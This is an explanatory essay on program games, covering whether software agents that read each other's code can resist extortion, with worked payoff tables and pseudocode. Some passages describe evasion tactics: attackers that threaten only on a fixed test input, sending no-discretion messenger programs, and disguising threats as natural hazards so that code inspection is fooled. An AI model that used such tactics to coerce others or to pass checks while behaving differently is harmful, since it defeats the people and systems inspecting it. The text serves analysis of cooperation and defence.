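# Mutual Code Reading as a Defence against Extortion

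## What is the extortion problem between agents that can read each other's code?

Extortion is the demand for payment under threat of harm, and its success depends a good deal on what the two sides know about each other. A kidnapper who knows that a family will pay takes a smaller risk than one who has to guess. Software agents are unusual because one can sometimes read the code another uses to make decisions. If that code leads an agent to pay whenever someone threatens it, an extortionist can find this out before making any threat. One possible defence is for the target to read the attacker's code too, so that it can recognise an extortionist and refuse to pay, or strike back. Whether this defence works is a question for game theory, which mathematically studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and for decision theory, which studies what makes a choice rational.

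### Games between programs

The standard model comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). In a program game, each player submits a program instead of picking an action as in an ordinary game. The program receives the other player's program as input and then chooses the action. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions to execute and a file that other programs can read and compare.

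His first example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is character for character the same as itself, and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submitted a different program, the two would no longer match and the other player's program would defect. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

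A "program" here can be something other than software. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, require only that every permitted program halts and outputs an action, whichever other program it receives. They count company bylaws, government constitutions and the weights of a trained model (the numbers that determine its output) as programs, alongside ordinary code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also mention decentralized autonomous organizations, which run on smart contracts, self-executing programs on a public blockchain that anyone can inspect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) adds the prompts that people write for language models. In experiments reported in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models have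 already written Python programs that received each other's source code before play.

An agent can have access to a program without understanding it. Nobody reads a billion weights the way a lawyer reads bylaws, and Critch and colleagues show that even two short, fully visible programs can produce an outcome that surprises their programmers.

### What counts as extortion

Extortion means demanding payment by threatening an act that would leave the threatener worse off and that it would do only to obtain payment. Baumann gives a minimal example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Pressing the button does not benefit Alice, so it is useful to her only as a way to make Bob pay.

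A shopkeeper who keeps the goods until the customer pays is, like an extortionist, making one thing conditional on another, and Baumann points out that we cannot distinguish the two cases by their payoffs alone. In both, the parties haggle over a sum that leaves each of them better off than a breakdown would. But trade leaves both sides better off than they would have been by default, whereas extortion leaves the target with only options that are worse than the default. Baumann suggests defining the default as what each party would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility, though he concedes that the notion is vague. Under a definition like this, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically counts as extortion, although most people have reason to want such a law.

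A warning is different again, because it only reports the speaker's incentives. Schelling (1956) set such statements apart in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A firm might announce, for example, that it will cut its price if its competitor does. The firm would cut the price anyway, and the announcement only lets the competitor know. Similarly, a bank that warns a borrower it will repossess the house after missed payments would do so even if it knew the letter would have no effect, because repossession gets its money back. A borrower who treats the letter as extortion and refuses on principle loses the house. A usable defence therefore has to pick out the demands that are made only because someone might give in, rather than refuse every demand with a penalty attached.

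### The running example

The problem can be modelled as a small game in which an attacker may threaten a target. The payoffs below serve as the running example.

| What happens | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker threatens and the target pays | 3 | −3 |
| The attacker threatens, the target refuses, and the attacker carries out the threat | −1 | −10 |
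| The same, and the target retaliates | −5 | −11 |

The attacker has the advantage with these numbers. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann lists three rough conditions under which extortion works well. The first is that the attacker stands to gain a lot relative to what it could lose, and here it can gain 3 and lose 1. The second is that the target has little to gain by refusing. Compared with paying, refusing leaves the target 3 better off if the attacker backs down and 7 worse off if the attacker carries out the threat. The third is that the threatened act hurts the target much more than the attacker, and here it does 10 in harm to the target and 1 to the attacker.

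Each side has three programs to choose from. The attacker's are:

- Never-threaten, which never threatens anyone.
- Threaten-if-it-pays, which reads the target's program and threatens only if it finds that this target would pay.
- Always-threaten, which threatens every target and carries out the threat if the target refuses.

The target's are:

- Always-pay, which pays any threatener.
- Always-refuse, which pays none.
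- Pay-only-the-committed, which reads the attacker's program and pays only if that program is Always-threaten.

When Threaten-if-it-pays plays against Always-pay, the attacker's program takes the target's program as input and works out how it would respond to a threat. The target would pay, so the attacker threatens it, and the result is (3, −3). Against Always-refuse, the same attacker finds that the target would not pay, so it makes no threat, and the result is (0, 0). If it reads the target's code correctly, the attacker never gets −1.

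Suppose an attacker that cannot read its target's code has committed to carrying out its threat if the target refuses, and estimates the chance of payment at p. It gains 3 if the target pays and loses 1 if the target refuses, so a threat brings it 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, on average. Threatening is therefore better than leaving the target alone only if p is above one quarter. In a population where only one target in ten would pay, this attacker threatens nobody, while an attacker that can read code threatens only the targets that would pay and collects 3 from each. Access to the other side's reasoning can thus make things worse overall. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) draws this point from work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can simulate one another, where simulation can help them cooperate but can also reduce welfare by enabling new threats.

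The target's minmax payoff limits what the attacker can take. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on it when it responds as well as possible. For the target it is −3, since the target can always choose to pay. For the attacker it is 0, since the attacker can always decline to threaten. Tennenholtz calls this the threat point and proves that no player gets less than this in a program equilibrium.

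### Why a threat needs commitment

Whether always-pay is a foolish program to submit depends on what the attacker would do after a refusal. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and gains it nothing, while walking away leaves its payoff unchanged. An attacker that decides only at that moment, and considers only its own payoff, walks away. A target that foresees this refuses, and an attacker that foresees the refusal has no reason to make the threat. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) reaches the same result in an economic model, where a threat that can be carried out only once cannot extract money from the victim if carrying it out would leave the attacker worse off.

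The solution is commitment, a binding restriction on one's own later choices. Schelling's paradox is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A threat works the same way. The attacker commits to an act it would rather not perform, and if the target believes the commitment and gives in, the attacker never has to perform it.

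Commitments of this kind are hard to make in ordinary life. The buyer's bet fails if the seller cannot see it. As Schelling noticed, it may also fail if the seller can reach the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. Program games remove both obstacles by assumption. The submitted program runs as written, so nobody can stop it from carrying out the threat if the target refuses, and the target can read the line that makes it do so. A target facing Always-threaten can see that it will lose 10 if it refuses and 3 if it pays. Taken by itself, this is an argument for paying. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes more generally how, in games open to this sort of attack, a player with a self-executing commitment can coerce the others into obeying a threat.

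Programs also permit commitments that people can seldom make. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, distinguish a commitment to an action from a commitment conditional on the other players' actions, and both from a commitment that depends on other commitments. Always-threaten responds to what the target does: it carries out the threat if the target refuses and not otherwise. Threaten-if-it-pays and Pay-only-the-committed respond to the other side's program, that is, to its commitment. (The word "extortion" in that paper's title has a technical meaning. Harrenstein and colleagues use it for any profile in which each player, in a fixed order, makes the best commitment available given the commitments before it, whether or not anyone threatens harm.)

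### The proposed defence

The attacker in the example cares only about its own payoff, and prefers 3 to 0 and 0 to −1. If it reads the target's program before acting and sees that the program will refuse, it leaves the target alone. The target avoids the loss of 10 that makes refusal look reckless, because the attacker never makes the threat. Always-refuse therefore loses nothing, and the same readable code that exposed Always-pay to extortion protects it.

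A target that always refuses doesn't need to read the attacker's code; only the attacker needs to read the target's. But a target that can also read can distinguish extortion from legitimate demands. It can refuse a demand made only in the hope of payment, and still pay the bank and trade with its neighbours. It can also see why an attacker committed itself to a threat. If the attacker bound itself to carry out its threats because it expected bound attackers to collect, the target can refuse it too, and attackers that know this in advance have nothing to gain by binding themselves. In its strongest form, the defence is the claim that accurate reading on both sides ends extortion altogether, with no damage done and no honest bargain lost.

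Refusal leaves the attacker with −1 instead of the 3 it hoped for. Retaliation lowers that to −5 and lowers the target's own payoff by 1 more. Baumann observes that a counterthreat the target is certain to carry out is equivalent to a change in what each side loses if the original threat is carried out. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he will certainly press it in reply, then Alice in effect holds a button that costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. In the running example, an attacker that cannot read the target's code now risks a loss of 5 rather than 1 for a possible gain of 3, so it needs a chance of payment above five eighths rather than one quarter.

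Retaliation has the same weakness as the original threat. Once the harm is done, striking back lowers the target's payoff by 1 and repairs nothing, so it also requires a commitment. Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit to retaliating than to threatening, because retaliation is a response to a wrong. This point is about human psychology and gives no reason to expect the same of a program.

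The defence works only if the target can recognise a threatener from its program and the attacker sees the target's policy before choosing its own. Recognition is hard once attackers have a reason to disguise what they are. On timing, Schelling stressed that obstinacy helps before the threatener has committed himself, but not once the committed threat has arrived. He gives the example of police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver has no concession left to make, so the driver gains nothing by threatening him.

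If an attacker that has already become Always-threaten meets Always-refuse, the result is (−1, −10), the worst that either can get short of retaliation. Pay-only-the-committed avoids that loss by paying Always-threaten. It still deters Threaten-if-it-pays, which reads its code and makes no threat, but paying Always-threaten gives the attacker a reason to become that program. Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents that can simulate each other perfectly and finds two outcomes equally plausible. Either the attacker predicts that the target will refuse and makes no threat, or the attacker verifiably commits to following through, and the target predicts this and pays.

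## How can a program tell that another program would threaten it?

To refuse extortionists and still pay honest creditors, a target has to read the other program's text and predict what it would do. It can compare the text with one it already knows, run the program, or search for a proof about its behaviour. Researchers developed these methods mostly on the prisoner's dilemma, where a program has to predict whether the other will cooperate, so it helps to look at that game before turning to threats.

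### Comparing the text

Tennenholtz's program from the previous section needs only two lines:

```
ExactCopy(other):
    if other has the same text as ExactCopy: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

The comparison is quick and requires no understanding of what the text means. Before Tennenholtz, Howard wrote a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when given a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher interviewed in episode 49 of a podcast (Filan, 2026), dates the first proposal of such games to about 1984 and counts roughly three later reinventions. He says all the early papers arrived at this same program.

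A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects over any difference in the text. Oesterheld's examples are an extra space, or the same rule worded as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two people who both want cooperation and write sensible programs for it can therefore end up with mutual defection unless they agree on the exact text beforehand.

Looser checks on the text are easy to fool. In a tournament that Oesterheld places around 2014, many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained the right words and defected anyway. Similarly, if a target kept a list of known extortion programs, an attacker could avoid matching it by renaming a variable. If the target instead refused every program that was not on an approved list, it would also refuse harmless programs it had not seen before.

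### Running the other program

Simulation gets around differences in wording, because two programs that behave alike give the same result when run. The obvious version asks what the other program would do against this one, and copies the answer:

```
Copycat(other):
    run other on the text of Copycat
    return whatever other returned
```

This works against a program that always defects. But when two Copycats meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever returns an action.

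Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress with a small amount of chance. Later papers call his program the ε-grounded Fair Bot, where ε is a small probability:

```
GroundedFairBot(other):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run other on the text of GroundedFairBot
               return whatever other returned
```

When two GroundedFairBots meet, each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without running anything. Eventually one does, and the programs above it pass its answer up unchanged, so both players cooperate. The chain has an average length of 1/ε, which is twenty programs if ε is 0.05, and fewer than 1 per cent of chains are then longer than a hundred programs. Against a program that always defects, GroundedFairBot also defects, except in the 5 per cent of cases where it cooperates straight away. A smaller ε makes that mistake rarer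 but the chains longer. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* names long running times as one of the method's drawbacks.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the simulated programs take the place of the earlier rounds. The method does not extend easily to larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that with three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. That is more than one whenever ε is below a half, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out.

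### Searching for a proof

A program can also look for a proof of what the other will do, without running it. Critch and colleagues study a program they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which later work calls DupocBot. The number k is its budget, the length of the longest proof it will consider:

```
DupocBot(k)(other):
    for every text of up to k characters:
        if the text is a valid proof that
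           other cooperates with DupocBot(k): cooperate
    if no such text exists: defect
```

No program can exploit DupocBot if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only when it has found a proof that the other program cooperates, so the other program does cooperate. Spaces and variable names in the other program's code don't affect the decision, because the proof is about behaviour.

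Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other when k is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will cooperate, which looks circular. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95 per cent guessed that the search would end without a proof and the program would defect.

The reason is a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P itself. Here, P is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If P has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

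Critch and colleagues sketch where the proof of cooperation comes from. In logic, one can construct a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, then the two programs cooperate". Suppose that it does have a proof. Then the programs can prove that they cooperate, and once they find that proof, they do cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate, which is exactly what the sentence states. This argument therefore proves the sentence, so the programs cooperate. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch proved a version for programs with limited computing resources, so the result applies to programs that could exist.

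The same theorem has a less welcome consequence. CUPOD, or CupodBot, gives the other side the benefit of the doubt:

```
CupodBot(k)(other):
    for every text of up to k characters:
        if the text is a valid proof that
           other defects against CupodBot(k): defect
    if no such text exists: cooperate
```

CupodBot looks like the more cooperative of the two programs because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because their prediction of defection is self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues warn that something similar can happen between institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to expect defection, and the cooperation can end if they let each other see how they work.

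They left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They guessed that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but the symmetry argument for this had a gap. The programs are mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, but the proof checker they both use is not symmetric between the two actions. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions exactly alike. Exchanging the actions throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image must play opposite actions against each other. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. The result holds for every k, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified it. The theorem covers only their proof system, and a system without that symmetry would need its own argument.

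CupodBot does badly against DupocBot because it cooperates and gets nothing in return. CupodBot will cooperate and DupocBot will defect, but neither program finds a proof of what the other will do, so each falls back on its default.

### A test for threats

In the running example, the target tries to determine whether the attacker would threaten it if it would pay when threatened. This is difficult because the target's program either pays this attacker or doesn't. If it doesn't, the question is about a match that never takes place, between the attacker and some other target that pays.

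If the target refuses whenever it can prove the plain logical implication "if I pay, then this attacker threatens me", then with a large enough budget it refuses everybody, including the bank that holds its mortgage. In logic, an implication counts as true whenever its first half is false. If the target finds a proof of the implication, it refuses, which makes "I pay" false and the implication true whatever the attacker does. A proof would therefore make the implication true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues proved the same result for DIMCID, a program in the prisoner's dilemma that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. They showed that it defects against everyone. Critch and colleagues had offered DIMCID as an easy exercise and wrongly answered that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

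The target can better evaluate the counterfactual by giving the attacker's program the text of a program that certainly pays, then the text of one that certainly refuses, and comparing the results.

| Program making the demand | Given Always-pay | Given Always-refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Never-threaten | no threat | no threat |
| Threaten-if-it-pays | threat | no threat |
| Always-threaten | threat | threat |
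| A bank's reminder program | warning | warning |

If a program threatens a program that would pay but leaves alone one that would refuse, it is making threats to get paid. *PrudentBot*, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, similarly checks how its opponent would treat another program. The version in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent would, with high probability, defect against a program that always defects. This separates opponents that cooperate conditionally from those that cooperate with anyone.

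With this test, Pay-only-the-committed takes a single check:

```
Pay-only-the-committed(attacker):
    run attacker on the text of Always-refuse
    if it threatens: pay
    otherwise: refuse
```

This target avoids the infinite regress, which arose because each program ran the other to predict how it would be treated, by testing the attacker against a fixed program, Always-refuse. When Threaten-if-it-pays meets this target, it runs the target to predict whether it would pay. The target then runs a second copy of the attacker against Always-refuse. That copy runs Always-refuse, which refuses without running anything, so the copy makes no threat. The target therefore refuses, the original attacker predicts this and makes no threat, and the result is (0, 0).

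But an attacker can also prepare for a fixed test case. Suppose an attacker threatens any target whose text is exactly Always-refuse and otherwise behaves like Threaten-if-it-pays. When Pay-only-the-committed runs this attacker on Always-refuse, the attacker threatens, so the target classifies it as committed and pays 3. The attacker loses 1 through this pretence when it meets a real target with that exact text, but loses nothing when it meets a refuser with an extra space in its code. Duclaux and colleagues make the general point that a player tested from outside, on only certain inputs, can behave in any way on all the others. Tests therefore deter only if the player cannot distinguish them from real encounters.

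A target that can read the code can avoid this problem by paying only if it proves that the attacker threatens every target, whatever that target's program. This is possible because a proof can cover every possible input at once. The pretender doesn't threaten every target, so no such proof exists and the target refuses to pay. The pretender reads the target's code, finds that it is not Always-refuse and that it would not pay, and makes no threat. The target also refuses Threaten-if-it-pays, which then makes no threat either. A sound system has no proof of a false statement at any length, so a small budget does no harm in either case, and only an attacker that really does threaten every target can collect.

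The bank also passes the test, as it should, but for the same reason as Always-threaten. Both make their demand of payers and refusers alike. They differ in whether they gain by following through, and the target can tell this only if it knows the payoffs as well as the code.

### When the search finds nothing

No test of this kind can work for all programs. Suppose a target had a detector that took any attacker's program and correctly reported whether it would threaten this target. An attacker that can read the target can copy the detector out of the target's code and use it as follows:

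```
Contrary(target):
    run the detector on Contrary and target
    if it reports a threat: make no threat
    otherwise: threaten
```

The detector either reports something false about Contrary or never reports anything. Requiring every program in the game to halt does not help, because if the detector always halts, so does Contrary, and the detector is still wrong about it. Rice's theorem shows more generally that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites this as a practical obstacle to program equilibrium and proposes using language models to interpret code approximately. These models can misread code, and a later section covers how such errors affect the defence.

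The theorem rules out only a detector that is right about every program. A target can see at once that Always-threaten would threaten it, and can check many ordinary programs without trouble. Other programs are hard to check even though nobody designed them to be. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

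A target with a limited budget will sometimes find no proof either way, and it still has to act. In a simple example from Critch and colleagues, CupodBot with a budget of ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than ten characters. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects against the same program.

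The outcome then depends on what the target does when it cannot prove what kind of program it faces. If it pays unless it can prove that the demand is extortion, an attacker can collect 3 by writing code too tangled to analyse. If it refuses unless it can prove that the attacker is committed, tangled code earns the attacker nothing. DupocBot similarly withholds cooperation from programs it cannot verify. Refusing by default hurts the target when the tangled program turns out to be Always-threaten, and it also leaves an honest creditor with badly written software unpaid.

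A larger budget helps, but it may not be enough to prove that a program is harmless when it is harmless only because its own search failed. For example, an attacker might threaten a target only if it finds a proof that the target would pay. To prove that this attacker won't threaten it, the target has to prove that the attacker's search fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can take more space than the search did.

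One argument uses a program that searches, within a budget k, for a proof that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, which would make the proven statement false, and a sound system rules that out. The search therefore fails and the program defects. A proof that the search fails would also show that the program defects, so if that proof fit within the same budget, the search would have found it. This means that some failed searches can't be proved to fail within the budget of the search itself. How much larger the budget must be in general depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Two programs with equal budgets may therefore be harmless to each other without either being able to prove it.

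### Delegates and boulders

An attacker may not need to hide anything in its code if it can get the target to read a different program. It can send a delegate that has no discretion, like Schelling's police officers with their numbered tickets.

Suppose the attacker reads the target's code and, if it predicts that the target will pay, sends a messenger program whose only code is Always-threaten. The messenger threatens whether or not the target would pay, and it cannot withdraw the threat. A target running Pay-only-the-committed reads the messenger's code, correctly classifies it as committed, and pays. The decision to threaten only those who would pay is in the sender's code, which the target never sees. Firms use a milder version of this tactic when they put a customer through to staff who have no authority to discuss terms.

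The attacker can go further and make the delegate look like no agent at all. A driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, because holding firm can't deter it. Any workable policy has to give way to natural hazards like this, so an attacker gains by making its threat look like one, with code that contains no demand, no payoffs and no mention of the target's response. For example, a program might wipe a disk every midnight unless the owner has renewed a certain licence. This could be careless engineering, or somebody could have built it to sell licences.

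The natural reply is that the target should ask who gains. If someone pushed the boulder to collect money from drivers who swerve, the target should treat that person and the boulder as one attacker. This works well for the messenger too, if the target can find the sender and read its code. Together, the sender and messenger threaten a target that would pay and leave alone one that would refuse. The pair is Threaten-if-it-pays in two parts, so the target can refuse it as it would the original, and the sender gains nothing by using a messenger.

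Checking who gains, though, can flag innocent parties and miss extortionists. The bank gains when the borrower pays, and a landlord gains by collecting rent, but neither is an extortionist. A garage at the foot of a rocky hillside gains when drivers swerve to avoid falling rocks and end up in a ditch, but it didn't loosen the rocks, and they would fall just as often if drivers stopped swerving. The test can also miss an attacker that profits in ways that leave no trail. The attacker could hold shares in the firm that sells the licences, or want a reputation for carrying out its threats.

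These cases suggest that the target should instead ask whether the demand would have arisen if the sender had known that the target would refuse. It would have in the cases of the rocks and the bank, but not in the case of the messenger. This applies the earlier counterfactual to whoever created the program instead of to the program itself. Knowing who gains is useful evidence because it helps the target work out whom to suspect.

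A program's code may not show why it makes threats. A program game gives the target the text of the program it faces, but no information about where that text came from. Two copies of Always-threaten can have different origins. One was a more flexible attacker that rewrote itself because it expected targets to pay committed attackers. The other exists because of a programming mistake. The texts are identical, so comparing them, running them and proving things about them all give identical results. To learn why an attacker bound itself, the target therefore needs evidence from outside the program, such as records of earlier versions or of who paid for the work. Without that evidence, the target has to respond to both copies in the same way, so it cannot pay the accidental one without also paying the deliberate one.

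## Does mutual code reading rule out extortion in equilibrium?

A target that must treat every copy of Always-threaten alike must either pay them all or refuse them all. The better choice depends on which programs attackers submit, and attackers choose their programs according to what they expect targets to do. Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for equilibria, pairs of programs in which each is a best reply to the other. Accurate reading on both sides does not end extortion, because some program equilibria include a payment under threat. A theorem in the paper that introduced program equilibrium implies that such equilibria exist in the running example and in many other games.

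### The folk theorem for programs

Players who meet repeatedly can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, because each can punish the other in later rounds for what it does now. Economists call this result the folk theorem. Tennenholtz showed that programs that read each other's code can achieve much the same in a game played only once. They don't need later rounds, because each program can respond to a change in the other's code before either acts.

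According to the theorem, a pair of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that the players can produce it with some pair of actions, each randomising independently if they wish. It must also give each player at least their minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them.

To apply this to the running example, we need its underlying simultaneous game, in which nobody announces anything. The attacker either harms the target or leaves it alone, and the target either pays 3 or keeps its money. Harm lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and the target's by 10, whether or not the target pays. The attacker's payoff is listed first.

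| | Target keeps | Target pays |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker leaves | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Attacker harms | −1, −10 | 2, −13 |

In this game, the attacker's program contains a threat if it harms targets that don't pay and leaves the others alone.

The target can limit the attacker's payoff to 0 by keeping its money, since the attacker's best reply is then to leave. The attacker can limit the target's payoff to −10 by harming it, since the target's best reply is then to keep its money. (The first section gave the target's minmax payoff as −3 because it assumed that payment always prevents harm. Here, the attacker can harm a target that has already paid.) Peace (0, 0) and extortion (3, −3) both give the attacker at least 0 and the target at least −10, so program equilibria can support either outcome.

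Tennenholtz's proof includes a recipe for writing the programs. Both players submit the same text, which looks up whose side it is running on. The text gives each side a part to play and a punishment to impose if the other player has submitted anything else. This version keeps the peace:

```
Truce(other):
    if other has the same text as Truce:
        as attacker: leave
        as target: keep
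    otherwise:
        as attacker: harm
        as target: keep
```

And this one sustains extortion:

```
Tribute(other):
    if other has the same text as Tribute:
        as attacker: leave
        as target: pay
    otherwise:
        as attacker: harm
        as target: keep
```

If both players submit Tribute, the result is (3, −3). If the target submits anything else, such as a program that keeps its money, the attacker's copy of Tribute harms it, and it gets −10 at best. If the attacker submits anything else, the target keeps its money, and the attacker gets 0 at best. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so this is an equilibrium. The same check works for Truce, whose text differs from Tribute's in one word besides the name.

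A peaceful equilibrium doesn't require a program as elaborate as Truce. An attacker's program that always leaves and a target's program that always keeps its money are also in equilibrium, though neither reads any code, because each action is best for its player whatever the other does. Duclaux and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind in the underlying game remains a program equilibrium no matter how much the programs can see of each other.

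They also prove that if each player can change its program without the other side noticing, and neither player randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the underlying game. In the running example, that leaves only (0, 0). An attacker gains nothing from a costly rule about punishing refusal if the target can't tell whether the rule is there, and a target gains nothing by paying if the attacker can't tell whether it will. Extortion in this simultaneous game therefore requires some ability to read programs, which mutual reading provides.

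The theorem also supports outcomes that are worse for both sides than ordinary extortion. Tennenholtz's programs can choose between actions at random, so both players could submit a version of Tribute in which the target pays and the attacker then tosses a coin to decide whether to harm it anyway. On average the attacker gets 2.5 and the target gets −8. Each payoff is above that player's minmax payoff, so this is also an equilibrium. The attacker can't drop the coin toss on its own, because the target's program would then read a different text and not pay.

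Extortion in equilibrium doesn't require an exact match between texts, so it doesn't depend on the unlikely event that two strangers both submit Tribute. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* examines what programs can sustain by running each other instead of comparing texts. In general, such programs need a shared source of random numbers to sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. But they don't need one in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The running example is such a game, since payment always moves 3 from the target to the attacker and harm always has the same effect on payoffs. Programs that respond to behaviour can therefore sustain extortion here as well.

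The basic idea also does not depend on the very simple language Tennenholtz used in his proof, in which every program halts because there are no loops. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, developed a model that allows general programs and discounts the players' payoffs for the time spent computing.

### Can the target decline to take part?

Nobody forces a target to submit Tribute, so perhaps it could avoid committing at all. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) includes that option in its model. Each player chooses a commitment device, such as a lawyer with fixed instructions or a published pricing rule, and the device picks an action based on which device the other player chose. A player can also choose a neutral device, which plays a given action. The other player's devices must respond the same way to every neutral device,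 so a player who declines to commit also keeps its action private.

In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, and it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate.

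The devices respond to each other rather than to each other's actions, which avoids a contradiction that conditional commitments can easily produce. Suppose two shops each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues therefore require every advertisement to determine a price for each advertisement the competitor might place. Program games avoid the same contradiction by requiring every program to halt and output an action.

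They prove that any finite two-player game has a set of voluntary devices whose equilibria yield every feasible payoff pair that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs. Feasible pairs include those that require the players to randomise jointly. In the proof, each player submits a fallback action, a number between 0 and 1, and a proposed agreement that describes a lottery over pairs of actions. If the two agreements match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the result of the lottery. A player who picks a number uniformly at random ensures that the draw is fair, whatever number the other picks. If the agreements don't match, both players' fallback actions take effect.

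The same construction supports extortion in the running example. Both players submit the agreement "the attacker leaves and the target pays", with harming as the attacker's fallback and keeping the money as the target's. The target can opt out by choosing a neutral device, but this doesn't protect it from the attacker's commitment, because the agreements no longer match and the attacker's fallback takes effect. The target then gets −10 if it keeps its money and −13 if it pays anyway, since the attacker's device can't distinguish the two cases.

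Joint randomisation can give players higher payoffs in some games. Kalai and colleagues describe one in which two players can fight over a prize worth 10 or give it up. If both players are to get the same payoff, independent randomising gives each at most 3⅛, while a joint lottery over who gives way gives each 5. In the running example, though, each action has the same effect on payoffs whatever the other player does, so independent randomising already reaches every payoff that a joint lottery could, and the two theorems allow the same results.

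### The six programs against each other

The folk theorems show which outcomes some pair of programs could sustain when people may write any program. We now restrict the game to the six programs from the first section, which are closer to what somebody might actually submit. Here the attacker makes an explicit threat and always withdraws it if paid. The attacker's payoff is again listed first, and equilibria are in bold.

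| | Always-pay | Always-refuse | Pay-only-the-committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-threaten | 0, 0 | **0, 0** | 0, 0 |
| Threaten-if-it-pays | 3, −3 | **0, 0** | 0, 0 |
| Always-threaten | **3, −3** | −1, −10 | **3, −3** |

In four cells, each program is a best reply to the other. Two of these cells are peaceful, with Always-refuse facing Never-threaten or Threaten-if-it-pays. The other two result in extortion, with Always-threaten facing Always-pay or Pay-only-the-committed.

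Both peaceful equilibria use Always-refuse, the target program that reads nothing. Pay-only-the-committed, the target program that reads the attacker's code, also reaches the peaceful outcome (0, 0) against Threaten-if-it-pays, but that pair is not an equilibrium because the attacker can get 3 by switching to Always-threaten.

If attackers could not commit themselves unconditionally, the bottom row would be removed. The remaining table has four equilibria, all of them peaceful, in which either Always-refuse or Pay-only-the-committed faces either of the other two attackers. Here the defence works as its supporters hope, because it defeats attackers that threaten only a target that would pay. It fails against Always-threaten, which threatens regardless, because the target learns from reading the code that it faces a committed attacker, and this gives it a reason to pay.

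### Why doubt favours paying

Of the two target programs that resist Threaten-if-it-pays, Pay-only-the-committed weakly dominates Always-refuse, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. Both get 0 against Never-threaten and Threaten-if-it-pays. Against Always-threaten, Pay-only-the-committed loses 3 and Always-refuse loses 10.

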